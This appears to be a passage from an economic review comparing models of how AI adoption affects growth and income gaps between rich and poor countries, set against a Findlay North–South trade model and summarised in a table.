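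*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), a successor from the IMF, applies similar ideas to Asia. It uses an overlapping-generations model, in which young people live on wages and older people own assets. In the model, advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster at once. Emerging economies adopt it later, and their growth slows at first because capital becomes more expensive before they have any AI. The divergence is temporary, but it could last a long time. Reforms that raise productivity and skills bring adoption forward and make the eventual gain larger.

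Che and colleagues also find that AI could widen inequality within countries. Skilled workers gain most because AI complements their work, and older households gain because a larger share of national income goes to owners of capital. An importing country could therefore catch up with the leaders while its young workers fall behind.

### AI as a rise in productivity

Another group of studies represents AI as a rise in each country's productivity, without modelling the machines. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, calculate the size of that rise from how many of a country's jobs AI could affect, how well its institutions, skills and digital networks prepare it, and its access to chips and data. As many as 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, against 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries.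 Cerutti and colleagues then enter the productivity gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which divides every region into three sectors and solves for their prices and output together.

Over ten years, world output rises by 1.3 per cent in the low scenario and nearly 4 per cent in the high one. The United States gains most, at 1.9 and 5.6 per cent. Advanced economies gain up to about twice as much as low-income countries in the main scenarios. When poorer countries have limited access to AI, its effect on growth is more than three times as large in the United States as in those countries. Better preparation narrows the difference but doesn't remove it.

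These gaps are small compared with Proenca's. If American output rose by 5.6 per cent over ten years and a low-income country's by 2.8 per cent, a country that started at a tenth of American income would end at 9.7 per cent of it. Normal differences in growth between countries are much larger.

The model also has an effect that favours importers. AI improves services that countries mostly don't export, such as health care and education, making them cheaper in the United States, so the dollar could lose value against poorer countries' currencies. Tokens priced in dollars would then cost importers less in their own currencies. This exchange rate covers all prices, including those of American hospitals, so it is only loosely related to Findlay's terms of trade.

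*AI Meets Trade* gives more weight to imports. It covers the OECD and G20 economies and estimates that AI will raise growth in real income per head by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year over the next decade. Over ten years, that difference would widen the gap between the countries that gained least and most by about 9 per cent. According to SUERF's *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, the model includes trade in parts, services and finished products across 76 countries and 45 sectors. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain because the products other countries make with it become cheaper, just as Findlay's South would gain from cheaper Northern goods.

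Two related studies look at what countries produce. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, expect poorer countries to gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services, where AI helps most. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Growth in Advanced and Emerging Economies*, estimate that generative AI will widen income differences in the near term. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, focus on economies below a threshold of education and skill, and recommend making AI cheaper to learn and use there as well as easier to get.

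### Cheaper imported AI and formal workers

All of these productivity studies treat AI as free. Montes-Rojas and colleagues instead model it as imported capital with its own world price, which is closer to the question of what importers pay. In their model, a formal sector makes tradable goods with ordinary capital, formal workers and imported AI, while an informal sector uses only labour and makes things people buy locally. The country can borrow abroad, but the more it owes, the higher the interest rate it pays.

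In the simulations, a 1 per cent fall in the world price of AI has two opposing effects on formal workers. Firms replace some of them with the cheaper AI, but firms' costs also fall, so they produce more and need more workers. Whether formal workers benefit overall depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal labour.

In a simplified calculation with round numbers rather than the paper's calibration, AI makes up 5 per cent of formal firms' costs, wages stay the same, and firms sell 1.5 per cent more for every 1 per cent that their costs fall. A 1 per cent fall in the price of AI then cuts these firms' costs by 0.05 per cent and raises their output by 0.075 per cent.

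| Elasticity of substitution between AI and formal labour | Workers per unit of output | Output | Formal jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.025% | +0.075% | +0.05% |
| 1.5 | −0.075% | +0.075% | no change |
| 3 | −0.15% | +0.075% | −0.075% |

In the full model, wages and other prices change as well. Each extra worker AI pushes into the informal sector adds less output there than the one before. When AI complements formal workers and people leave the informal sector, informal goods become scarcer and more expensive, which slows the move out of the sector. Formal firms can't keep hiring at a fixed wage, as employers can in Lewis's model. Montes-Rojas and colleagues find that AI that complements workers raises output, wages and investment more than AI that replaces them does.

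The evidence they cite for Latin America leans towards the better case. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimate that 2 to 5 per cent of jobs there are at serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 per cent could become more productive. Informal workers are less exposed to AI, so they face less risk from it but also gain less.

The simulated price fall is tiny and fades over time, whereas the actual price of a given AI task has fallen steeply. The results therefore indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. They also don't predict either equal growth across countries or a widening gap between them, because the model contains only one country and returns to its old path after the shock.

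### Countries that would like to sell compute

An importer might escape its position by selling compute instead of buying it. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, asks whether countries with cheap electricity can do this. He calibrated a trade model of 85 countries that can each produce a limited amount of compute and sell it to the others. Distance adds to the cost because answers take longer to arrive, and buyers add a premium for suppliers they don't trust, for instance because of weak data protection or poor political relations.

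Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost of a unit of compute and costs much the same everywhere, so even a country with free electricity and free buildings could undercut the average producer by only about 10 per cent. Production costs differ between countries by 12 to 20 per cent, and a modest premium for distrust therefore cancels the advantage of cheap power. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the export potential of low-cost developing countries.

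Financing affects the cost of compute more than electricity does. Large American-style cloud companies can raise money at rates about 10 percentage points lower than a locally financed company in a developing country. Lokshin calculates that this gap adds about $0.29 to the local company's cost per chip-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Over a full year, it adds about $2,500 per chip.

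Actual investment fits this pattern. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. But the distrust premium is much harder to measure than the price of electricity, so the ranking of costs is more reliable than the forecast of which countries will export.

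The model contains no growth, so it doesn't directly test the growth tie between North and South. But its cost shares imply that a successful exporter selling at cost would spend about $90 of every $100 it earned on replacing imported hardware. Coffee growers in Findlay's South keep a far larger share of what they earn.

### Whose work AI replaces, and who owns it

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse what poorer countries have gained from world trade over the past half-century. They argue that AI reduces the need for the labour that many of these countries sell and the natural resources that many of the others sell, and that it creates markets in which the best seller takes nearly everything. They illustrate the last point in INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases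 in Prosperity* with a village cobbler. The best cobbler used to mend only a few more shoes than the next best, but if she could produce unlimited shoes, everybody would go to her.

Each of these effects has a counterpart in the extended Findlay model. Labour-saving AI puts a ceiling on θ, and a dominant seller's mark-up makes the South's economy smaller without changing its long-run growth. Resource-saving AI reduces the demand for exports such as copper. If the North needed 1 per cent less of the South's good each year for the same income, the South would grow by 2 per cent a year instead of 3. Starting at half of Northern output, Southern output would fall to about 40 per cent of it after 24 years. Labour-saving and resource-saving AI can therefore both keep the South's growth below the North's, but market power alone can't.

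*Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, is a counterexample. It simulates the spread of robots in the North and finds that this may raise wages and welfare in the South. Northern wages fall at first but are likely to recover as robots become even cheaper. The North becomes richer overall and can buy more from the South, as in Findlay's model.

AI may replace skilled work before it replaces manual work. *What will AI do to global inequality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, analyzes this case using the Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard theory of trade in which countries export goods that rely on the resources they have in abundance. The North has many skilled workers and the South many unskilled ones. If AI can do everything a skilled worker does, skilled labor becomes abundant and skilled wages fall, while unskilled workers become relatively scarce and earn more.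 Wages in the two regions converge, mainly because the North's skilled workers lose their advantage.

Income per head diverges anyway, because the owners of AI collect what skilled workers used to earn. The post assumes that the North receives 80 per cent of this income. In a world of 100 people, 20 of them in the North, $100 of AI income would give each Northerner $4 and each Southerner 25 cents. The South would have to receive about two-thirds of AI income to keep the gap from widening, but it now owns a low single-digit share of AI capital.

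If many companies sold equally good AI, its price would fall to the cost of running it and the gain would go to its users instead. The steep fall in the price of older capabilities suggests this is already happening with last year's models, though not with the best ones. The post also assumes that skills explain the whole difference between rich and poor countries, when they account for roughly half, and it leaves out growth and investment.

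The post and Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, disagree on what poorer countries should own. The post recommends a stake anywhere in the AI supply chain, but does not count a local data centre owned by foreigners. Proenca wants firms in poorer countries to accumulate AI-driven machines themselves, and is sceptical of governments that buy shares in AI companies. Findlay's equation supports Proenca's view on domestic output, which grows with the machines in the country, but shares could still protect the country's income.

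### The models side by side

The last column uses the terms of the three predictions: equal growth, a fixed gap and a widening gap.

| Model | How AI enters | Main result | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findlay, for comparison | As an imported machine | Southern growth settles at the Northern rate | Fixed in total output |
| Coefficient Giving | Machines take over tasks, ten years later in poorer countries | Income a fifth of what it would be without the delay | Widens for 25 years, then depends on the aftermath |
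| Alonso and colleagues | Robots that replace labour get better | Capital moves to the rich country | Widens, and the loss may be permanent if robots replace only the unskilled |
| Che and colleagues | Countries adopt a capital-intensive technology at different times | Late adopters first face dearer capital | Widens temporarily, perhaps for long |
| Cerutti and colleagues | A rise in productivity that depends on jobs, preparation and access | Advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income ones | Widens by a few per cent in ten years |
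| *AI Meets Trade* | A rise in productivity that spreads through trade | 0.1 to 0.95 points more growth a year | Widens between early and late adopters |
| Montes-Rojas and colleagues | Imported capital with a world price | Formal jobs rise or fall, depending on substitution | No prediction |
| Lokshin | A service that countries can export | Cheap power seldom creates an exporter | No prediction |
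| Korinek and Stiglitz | Saves labour and resources, and favours a few sellers | Poorer countries may lose their export markets | Widens |
| *What will AI do to global inequality* | Replaces skilled workers | Wages converge, incomes diverge | Widens unless the South owns about two-thirds of AI income |

### Why most of them predict a widening gap

One reason is that Findlay's result describes where two economies settle, while most of these simulations cover the ten or twenty-five years after AI arrives. Findlay's own model can produce a widening gap over such a period. In the earlier case where Northern growth doubles to 6 per cent, the South's machines per 100 units of Northern output fall from 200 to about 123 after 25 years. That is a loss of almost two-fifths in relative volume, although Southern growth is on its way to 6 per cent. At current prices the gap does not widen, because coffee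 has become more expensive.

Another difference is that Findlay's basic model rules out capital movement. If Southern owners invested a fifth of their savings in the North, Southern growth would fall from 3 to 2.4 per cent at first. Fewer machines would mean less coffee, so θ would rise from 0.5 to 0.625 and growth would return to 3 per cent. The South would end up with 160 machines instead of 200 but the same long-run growth rate, so the flow of capital from poor to rich countries in Alonso and colleagues' model does not contradict Findlay. For the gap to keep widening, owners would have to send a larger share of their savings abroad every year.

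Replacing Southern labour breaks the tie between Southern and Northern growth. It caps the price of the South's export, so the South can grow more slowly than the North indefinitely. The labour-saving AI that Korinek and Stiglitz describe would have this effect, as would the robots that replace unskilled labour in the IMF's 2020 model. In a model where AI replaces only skilled work, the prices of Southern exports such as coffee and garments can still rise.

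Some of the disagreement comes from what the newer models leave out. In the models of Coefficient Giving and of Cerutti and colleagues, poorer countries don't pay for AI with exports, so the results can't depend on how much those exports buy. Montes-Rojas and colleagues do include payments for imported AI, but the country they model is too small to affect the price of its exports. Findlay's price mechanism therefore can't operate in any of the three models, and their results can't count as evidence against it.
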